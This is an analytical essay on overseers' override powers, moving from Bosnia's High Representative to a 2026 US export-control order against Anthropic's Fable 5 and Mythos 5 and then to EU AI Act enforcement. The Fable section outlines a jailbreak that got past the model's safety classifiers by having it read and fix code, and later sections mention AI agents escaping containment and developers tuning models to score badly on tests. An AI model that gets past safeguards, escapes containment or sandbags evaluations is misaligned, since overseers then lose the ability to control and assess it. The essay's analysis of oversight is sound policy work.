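Bosnia's leaders did not begin to compromise on the big questions once the override fell out of use, as they should have if the override had been what stopped them. EU and American officials brought the parties together at a military base near Sarajevo in October 2009, but the talks failed. Szewczyk wrote a few months later that everyone agreed the strategy of restraint had not worked.

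In April 2011 Republika Srpska's assembly approved a referendum on the High Representative's authority, and Inzko, who held the office, did not stop it. Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, defused the crisis by offering talks about the judiciary. So even though Inzko held back, Republika Srpska's leaders negotiated with another outsider rather than with the other Bosnian parties. Critics complained that Ashton had rewarded them for threatening to hold the referendum.

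The contract zone helps to explain why restraint was not enough. Suppose the country is at 30 on a scale where 0 means that the entities hold all the power and 100 means that the state does. Serb leaders want a lower number and Bosniak leaders a higher one. If everybody expects the High Representative to impose 50, Bosniak leaders will refuse anything less and Serb leaders anything more. If everybody expects him to do nothing, the country stays at 30 without a deal, so Serb leaders will refuse anything higher and Bosniak leaders anything lower. Restraint therefore creates no more room for agreement, and it benefits Serb leaders, who prefer the deadlock.

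Withdrawing an override does not by itself restore negotiation. Both sides must also stand to lose something from deadlock. The prospect of joining the EU was supposed to create that pressure, but the EU undermined it in 2008 by signing an association agreement with Bosnia without getting the police reform legislation it had demanded as a condition.

Szewczyk goes further and credits the Bonn powers with holding the country together. The constitution invites deadlock, and in his view the High Representative's decisions were a "release valve" without which the arrangement might have collapsed. A critic can accept this and still object that if the High Representative kept breaking deadlocks, Bosnia's leaders never had to repair the constitution that produced them. The two sides disagree about whether longer deadlock would have led to a new constitutional bargain or a new war.

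The worst paralysis was partly a reaction to the return of the override and partly a sign of what politicians do without one. In the OHR's 2022 report to the Security Council, Schmidt described a blockade of the state institutions that had produced the poorest legislative output of any term. The institutions had gone 16 months without a proper budget. Much of this followed the boycott over Inzko's genocide-denial law. In a 2021 poll of Republika Srpska's public cited by Beglerović, 57% agreed at least somewhat that the High Representative should not be able to impose such a law and that it had caused more problems than it solved. But 62% also agreed that politicians were using the dispute to avoid subjects like corruption and the economy.

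### A delayed imposition

In 2022 Schmidt tried giving the parties time to settle a dispute before he acted. It was over the Federation's House of Peoples, where ethnic caucuses can hold up the appointment of a government. A draft of the changes he planned to impose leaked in July, and thousands of people protested outside his office, many of them convinced that it favoured the main Croat party. He postponed the contested changes and gave the parties the summer to seek an agreement.

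They did not find one, and on 2 October, just after the polls closed in the general election, Schmidt imposed his changes. According to Ilanković, they enlarged the House of Peoples, altered the allocation of seats and the voting thresholds in its caucuses, and set deadlines for appointing the Federation's government. The US embassy supported him, while EU officials distanced themselves.

Ilanković criticises Schmidt for acting without public consultation. That is a fair complaint about the final text, but the parties had had weeks to produce their own. They had little reason to use that time. The leak had shown them roughly what the High Representative had in mind, so a party that preferred the draft to any likely compromise only had to wait, while one that hated it could hope that the protests, which had already led to one postponement, would lead to another. No party faced a penalty for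 failing to settle, and all of them were campaigning, which made it risky to be seen making concessions.

The imposed rules did not end the deadlock either. In April 2023 the Federation still had no new government, and Schmidt had to intervene again. One failure during an election campaign doesn't prove that a delay can never work. In 2007, the parties did reach a compromise on voting rules under Lajčák, but he had imposed a decision first, so they were bargaining over rules already in force.

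### The "5+2" conditions

After missing its first closing date, the Peace Implementation Council replaced dates with conditions. In February 2008 its steering board adopted what became known as the "5+2" agenda. The OHR's list of the requirements gives five objectives for the Bosnian authorities:

- divide public property between the state and the other levels of government
- settle the ownership of military property
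- carry out the arbitration award on Brčko, a district with its own international supervisor
- put public finances on a sustainable footing
- entrench the rule of law

The two further conditions were that Bosnia sign its association agreement with the EU and that the steering board assess the situation in the country positively.

Bosnia progressed quickly at first, completing three of the objectives and signing the EU agreement by 2011. Ilanković's statement that no item has been met is therefore too harsh. The two property questions and the board's assessment remained. In October 2026 the High Representative's office again reported no progress, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*.

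The property questions are difficult because the parties who must settle them disagree about whether they want the High Representative to leave. In a 2009 Gallup survey, about 60% of Bosniaks and of Croats considered the office necessary, while 63% of Serbs did not. A Bosniak leader who wants to keep the override has a reason not to settle, while a Serb leader who wants to end it would have to give up claims to land and buildings in exchange. The conditions therefore let each side block the High Representative's exit, because it depended on the kind of agreement that Bosnia's leaders had been failing to reach.

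The rule-of-law objective can be measured, though Ilanković finds it too vague, because the list ties it to adopting two strategies and a law on foreigners and asylum. The authorities could therefore satisfy it on paper without changing much in the courts. The steering board's assessment, by contrast, has no fixed test, and the governments that make it also control the override. Those governments probably had mixed motives. Ilanković claims that they never wanted the conditions met because the office gives them influence, but they had tried to close it in 2006, before there were any conditions.

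Bosnia's politicians also lost a reason to meet the conditions for closing the High Representative's office. In 2009 the EU's members said they would not consider a membership application while the office existed. Bosnia applied in 2016 and became a candidate in 2022, with the office still open. Schmidt left because of pressure from a foreign government, so anyone in Bosnia who wanted to weaken the office could conclude that lobbying in Washington worked better than meeting the conditions.

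### What caused what

The High Representatives intervened more when obstruction seemed worse, which would make the override look harmful even if it helped. The rise, fall and revival in their use of the powers therefore can't be read as a randomized experiment.

Other things changed along with the powers. The EU had 6,300 troops in Bosnia at the end of 2004 and 2,000 by September 2009. The High Representative's staff fell from about 700 in 2002 to 89 by 2020–21. Kosovo's moves towards independence encouraged talk of secession in Republika Srpska. Dodik, once a reformer with Western support whom the High Representative protected from removal in 1999, became the office's main opponent. Any of these could explain part of the obstruction after 2006.

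The best available comparison without an override is the period before the High Representative gained the Bonn powers. The parties agreed on very little then either, so the deadlock after 2006 could have happened without dependency. But those were the first two years after a war. Relations might have improved over the next decade if the High Representative had not been making the hard decisions. If so, the powers did lasting damage that can't be detected from the later deadlock. Researchers had the same difficulty with Buffalo, but they could use statistics there, which isn't possible with a single country.

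The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from individual decisions, such as the party's decision to make its place in government conditional on the High Representative's help. This evidence shows that an override can lead politicians to hand over decisions they were elected to make, but not how common this was or how long it lasted. During the years when the High Representative held back from using the powers, restraint alone did not bring agreement on the central disputes. Those years cannot show what would happen if the powers were permanently withdrawn, because they stayed in force throughout. A leader who refused to compromise in 2010 could still hope that a later High Representative would impose something better, and in 2022 one did impose new rules.

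## The 2026 United States order against Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic therefore knew much less about what the government could do to it than Bosnia's politicians, who knew roughly what the High Representative could do to them.

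Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Fable 5 is for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations, block requests that look like hacking, and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations may use it.

### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic began sharing an earlier version of Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project started with 12 partners and added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. When Anthropic proposed about 70 more, the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes the objection as a statement of disagreement, not a legal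 order, and the two sides kept talking.

The talks seemed to work at first. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the longer list damaged their trust in Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the AI company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

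The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before the June order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). So Anthropic had some warning that officials were considering export controls, but the threat concerned who could use Mythos, not whether Fable was safe to release.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing these models. A developer that took part would give the government access to a covered model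 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But that disclaimer doesn't cover the rest of the order, and section 5(a) leaves the agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law ten days later without breaching the order's text, even though the requirement fitted poorly with the order's voluntary approach.

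The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short. Neither problem fits the Fable case very well. Anthropic says it let the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable's safeguards for a total of thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch.

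### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

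Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

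Accounts of Friday differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused. Anthropic's sources say the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no details and no earlier mention of such a threat. Both accounts could be literally true if officials had spent the morning discussing a jailbreak without calling it a national security matter.

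According to the fullest accounts, Anthropic was given the 90 minutes in the phone call. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, although the 90 minutes are often described as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order.

In the bargaining model's terms, each side probably misjudged what would happen if the talks failed. Anthropic may have expected officials to back down, since nobody had used export law this way before and its lawyers could have found many flaws in the approach. The officials may have expected the company to give in. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, which suggests that at least one official tried to correct Anthropic's expectation.

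### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, made most of the government's public case. He said the jailbreak gave access to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company believed that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everybody would stop all frontier releases.

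Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement did not mention. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

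This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about whether the same technique could have drawn out something worse, which is what a worried official would want to know. Anthropic answers that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the report, considered the government's response far out of proportion. Within two days, more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

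Officials may have had other reasons. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks. One administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. If that was the real reason, no repair to Fable's safeguards could have satisfied the government on 12 June.

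### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic technical staff reached Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. They recovered under co-founder Tom Brown, while Amodei took a less active role, a change that people familiar with the talks said reduced friction. Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once the company addressed their security concerns.

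On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list held more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Fable stayed off until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

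The letter lifting the controls names three commitments that Anthropic had made, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks proactively and address them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them. It would notify the government about serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards. It would also set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

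Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so they aren't all concessions. The computing capacity is relevant because some officials had opposed the wider release of Mythos partly because they feared the government's own use would suffer. Capacity for testing is different from capacity for that use, but Anthropic still offered the overseer a resource as well as better safeguards.

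The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic.

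### The order as an override

| Feature | What is known | What was missing or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two provisions of export law, both cited in the letter | Any public explanation of why use of a model counts as an export |
| Trigger | A stated risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A threshold set in advance, and the facts behind the finding |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, and what officials told Anthropic by phone | Any published government evaluation |
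| Scope | All foreign nationals, and in practice every user | A reason for including citizens of allied countries |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | An expiry date and criteria for lifting the order |
| Appeal | Anthropic could apply for a licence | A known procedure for contesting the finding itself |

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Outsiders learned the terms of this one because Bloomberg obtained it. According to Bloomberg's report, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties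 but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

One of the two provisions allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that concern, but the law firm found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

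It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model is an export, because the user only sends prompts and gets answers while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

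The government has some possible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyberweapon, and he considered the legal framework at least plausible. Another argument is that a foreign company could copy a model's abilities by training its own model on large numbers of answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, because export law does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

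No court ruled on the order before the controls ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for ending it and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

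Amodei had argued a few days before the order that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism. The company was therefore objecting to the procedure, and the table suggests that this objection had some merit. The next section covers proposals for a better procedure.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

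Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had in effect created the worst kind of licensing regime, because it acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The article also argued that the export rules were a pretext, and that officials wanted the model gone for Americans too and knew Anthropic could comply only by switching it off.

The strongest support comes from an administration official, who told Axios that other models on the market were below the level of Mythos, but that any model at or above it would have to go through the government. That is prior approval for the most capable models, whatever the executive order calls it. The official's comments imply that developers remain free to release models below that level.

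The lack of a formal licence may still matter, because a licensing authority normally has to publish its conditions and answer applications. Under the arrangement after June, a developer could release a model without permission, but if it asked for permission, it had no right to an answer. Officials who had raised no objection before a launch could also change their minds afterwards, as they did three days after Fable's. When an overseer's silence offers so little protection, a cautious developer will want explicit approval.

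Lost sales alone would not justify asking the government before release. The controls lasted 18 days, while the review under Executive Order 14409 can take 30. If a developer lost the same revenue on each day offline, it would lose less from an 18-day shutdown than from a 30-day review. But Anthropic did not know on 12 June how long the order would last, and its customers had to rebuild their work around other models. The company had also just filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn the product off whenever it liked.

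### What developers and officials did next

On 26 June, the same day Mythos was partially cleared, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch at the government's request. The company called the limited launch a "short-term step" towards wider availability and said it wanted a repeatable process for later models. Altman wrote publicly that this was not quite the process OpenAI thought was best. According to Axios, the company also said such reviews were not sustainable.

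The administration finished the executive order's voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it by 13 October. That day, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it barred developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question was already a practical one, because the White House had reportedly made a request about the UK's testers in September.

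On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight described earlier. The accord has its own task force, and its milestones followed on 3 December, too recently to have had much effect on releases. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose export controls if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, and that right has no reported end date.

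### Negotiation or permission

One reading of these months is that the threat of an override led developers to negotiate. Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable on 12 June, and 18 days later it had a better classifier and a detailed plan for cooperation. It had also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Officials and developers could use such a scale to argue about evidence, which they had failed to do in June.

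The accord also fits this reading. Internal controls and board oversight, if companies take them seriously, strengthen a developer's own decision-making instead of moving decisions to the federal government.

The other reading is that developers learned to consult the government before releasing a model. A person familiar with the order told Axios that it would ultimately mean companies "will not screw with the White House". The best example is the release of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI changed its plans at officials' request and let them approve customers, even though they had not published any finding against the model. Anthropic's promise of early access also supports this reading, although the company formally kept the final decision.

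Much of this cooperation began before the order. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and had submitted its list of 111 organisations for approval weeks before the directive. All five major American developers had agreed to CAISI testing by May. The government was already asking developers to cooperate, though the order probably made its requests harder to refuse.

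OpenAI's limited release could support either reading. The company negotiated, in that it objected publicly and presented the arrangement as temporary, but it also did what officials asked. Deciding between the readings would require knowing whether OpenAI could have won different terms by offering better evidence, and neither side has published the discussions.

A developer can consult the government before a release without depending on it. It might sensibly ask the NSA which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model, for example. Developers would be dependent only if they got worse at judging releases themselves. The September decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that this hasn't happened, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns and the company made the decision without a public order. But it is one decision, and OpenAI made it when any developer could expect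 trouble for releasing a model that exceeded its authority.

The public record can't show how much the government's hostility to Anthropic influenced the order. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. If the dispute did influence the order, other developers may have learned mainly to stay on good terms with the administration, which would do little to improve their safety work.

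The framework's secrecy makes later behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose every covered model from now on goes through review and none is released over an official's objection. Developers might be fixing real problems during the 30 days, they might be giving in to whatever officials want, or officials might be objecting to nothing. An outsider who could see only the release dates could not tell which was happening.

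## Setting conditions for the use of an override

A conditional override lets the overseer act only if specified facts hold, it has enough evidence of them, and it has followed a set procedure. A developer can work out in advance what would cause it to lose control of a release. Its staff also can't pass every hard disagreement to the overseer, because the overseer has to refuse cases that don't qualify. But conditions take time to satisfy, and both the developer and the overseer can find ways around them.

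The EU's AI Act is a useful example because its conditions are public and the European Commission has begun to use them. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones have extra duties because these models may pose a "systemic risk", such as loss of control or large-scale cyberattacks. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

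### The powers in the AI Act

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. In the request, the Commission has to state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's information was insufficient to judge compliance. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

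Article 93 covers the strongest measures. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request a developer to:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- take mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

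*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these articles as powers that escalate in sequence, but their wording is looser. The test of a serious and substantiated concern applies to mitigation measures, but not expressly to withdrawal or recall. On a literal reading, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for mitigation measures, but could ask for the model's withdrawal without evaluating it.

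A judge would probably still expect good evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. But the Commission hasn't recalled a model yet, so no court has considered the point. Meanwhile, the wording gives officials a bad incentive to threaten withdrawal when they lack the evidence to request a safeguard, because the developer may then offer the safeguard to avoid withdrawal.

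That offer could come in a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may hold before it requests a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Because the developer still designs the remedy, it is less likely to become dependent on the overseer. But a developer may hurry to offer commitments before an evaluation shows how serious the problem is. Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies settle without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Other developers can then see what a company promised without learning what the law required of it.

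The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, add a faster route. In an urgent case the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules set no expiry date for such an order.

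### From August to December 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. The AI Office sent two sets of requests, so the dates may refer to different sets.

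One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers can therefore avoid formal questions by talking to the office early. This is efficient if the talks are demanding, but otherwise it lets developers escape scrutiny.

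In October the Commission began testing how far the Act reaches. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after their models' break-ins that summer, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

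The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the models were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the Commission can act only after containment has failed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a broader argument that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, the Commission could examine how a developer contains its models before one escapes.

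Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Requesting information is the mildest of its powers and the only one it had publicly confirmed using in its first four months of enforcement.

### Two proposals for tighter conditions

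The Atlantic Council article on the Fable 5 order proposes that the US Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would define the abilities that prompt a review, the line between a bug that a developer can patch and a national-security emergency, the notice period, and the appeals process. Congress would later turn them into law. Before an emergency order, the government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to four congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

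Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that developers would accept by contract, before any law requires one. Its team would work inside the company, and it could stop only actions on a short, published list:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

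A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop an action would not report to the chief executive.

| Condition | EU AI Act | Atlantic Council | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a stop | "Necessary and appropriate", or an urgent risk | Public criteria | A published list of actions |
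| Evidence | Prima facie breach for urgent orders; no express test for recall | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | For the contract to define |
| Time limit on an order | None stated | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | A short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend |
| Appeal | EU courts | A published process | A fast right of appeal |
| Decisions not to act | No general duty to explain | Not covered | Recorded and reviewed |

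The contract could take effect sooner than a law, but it would bind only the developers that sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. They therefore want the stops on training and release to take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to join isn't the only one bound. However, the last few developers needed to reach that number could then delay the stops for everyone.

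### The trigger

A trigger keeps the overseer out of ordinary disagreements. Suppose safety staff and product staff are again arguing over how far to restrict a release, on a scale from 0 to 100. If they can't agree, the company's leadership would choose 30, but the overseer would impose 60 if the case met the trigger. If both groups think there is a 25% chance of that, the expected restriction without an agreement is 37.5. If the safety staff find evidence that raises the chance to 75%, it rises to 52.5, and the product staff have to concede more.

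With an unconditional override, the safety staff could get 60 just by refusing to settle. A trigger rewards them for investigating instead, but it also gives the product staff a reason to discourage the investigation.

Developers can game a trigger that uses a measurable threshold. They might train a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold, or tune it to score badly on the relevant test. A vague trigger is harder for developers to avoid but easier for the overseer to stretch, as the High Representative did when he dismissed the mayor of Drvar. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that rules don't remove discretion, because somebody still has to define the trigger, measure it and decide whether the case meets it. They also warn that the parties to a contract may write the list of triggers so that it never applies.

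The Atlantic Council article objects to the classified benchmark in the June executive order because a company can't plan around a standard it can't see, though it accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass, so a reasonable compromise is to publish which ability is dangerous and what level counts as serious, but keep the questions secret.

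The overseer should also be able to learn of a problem from someone other than the developer. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert has to describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. An alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to.

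### How much evidence

An evidence standard is meant to stop the overseer acting on rumour or dislike. How high it should be depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that stopping a safe model costs C, that failing to stop a dangerous one costs H, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. A stop is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose H is 100 and each day of a mistaken stop adds 1 to C. If the overseer can find out in 10 days whether the model is dangerous, C is 10 and a stop is justified when p is above about 9%. If finding out takes 100 days, C is 100 and p has to be above 50%. So an overseer with quick, competent evaluators can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a slower overseer can.

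A legal standard of proof can easily be too strict for deciding when to use an override. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so a flagged model would have only a 32% chance of being dangerous. An overseer who had to show that danger was more likely than not could never act on this test alone, even though a ten-day stop would be well justified.

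The main problem with requiring a finding of broad, ongoing harm is that it would block an order to stop a model that could help somebody build a weapon if nobody has done so yet. An override should prevent harm from becoming broad. The requirement would probably also have prevented the Fable 5 order, since officials published no evidence that anyone was being harmed. It may make sense for a flaw that causes many small losses, but a severe or irreversible risk needs a standard based on the probability of harm.

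The EU's urgent orders have the opposite weakness. They can be issued on a prima facie finding, which is a sensible standard for a short stop while evaluators learn more. But the rules set no expiry date, so the Commission could keep a model off the market for months on evidence that justified only a few days.

Who makes the finding also matters. Under the Atlantic Council proposal, CAISI would make the finding and the export-control bureau would issue the order, so officials would find it harder to decide on an order first and then write the evidence for it themselves. But both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, and a Commerce Secretary who wants an order could press both. In the EU, the Commission investigates, requests measures and imposes the fines. The main outside checks are the courts and the right to send in independent experts.

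### The order of steps and notice

Requiring the overseer to try milder steps first prevents it from shutting down a model over a problem that a conversation could have fixed. It also gives the developer several chances to find its own solution. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls its technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

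The drawback is that a developer can cause delays by answering every question on the last permitted day, or by sending the overseer too many documents to read quickly. By early December the Commission was still reading replies about incidents that the companies had disclosed in July, and OpenAI had launched Astra in the meantime. A fixed sequence would therefore be dangerous without a way to skip steps. The AI Act allows this through urgent orders, but if an overseer skips steps too often, developers learn that the milder ones don't count.

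Notice lets a developer correct mistakes, prepare its customers and propose something less drastic. The EU gives a developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings that precede a fine. The draft rules allowed only 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The technology industry association CCIA Europe had asked for stronger rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). Article 93 sets no notice period for a request to withdraw a model.

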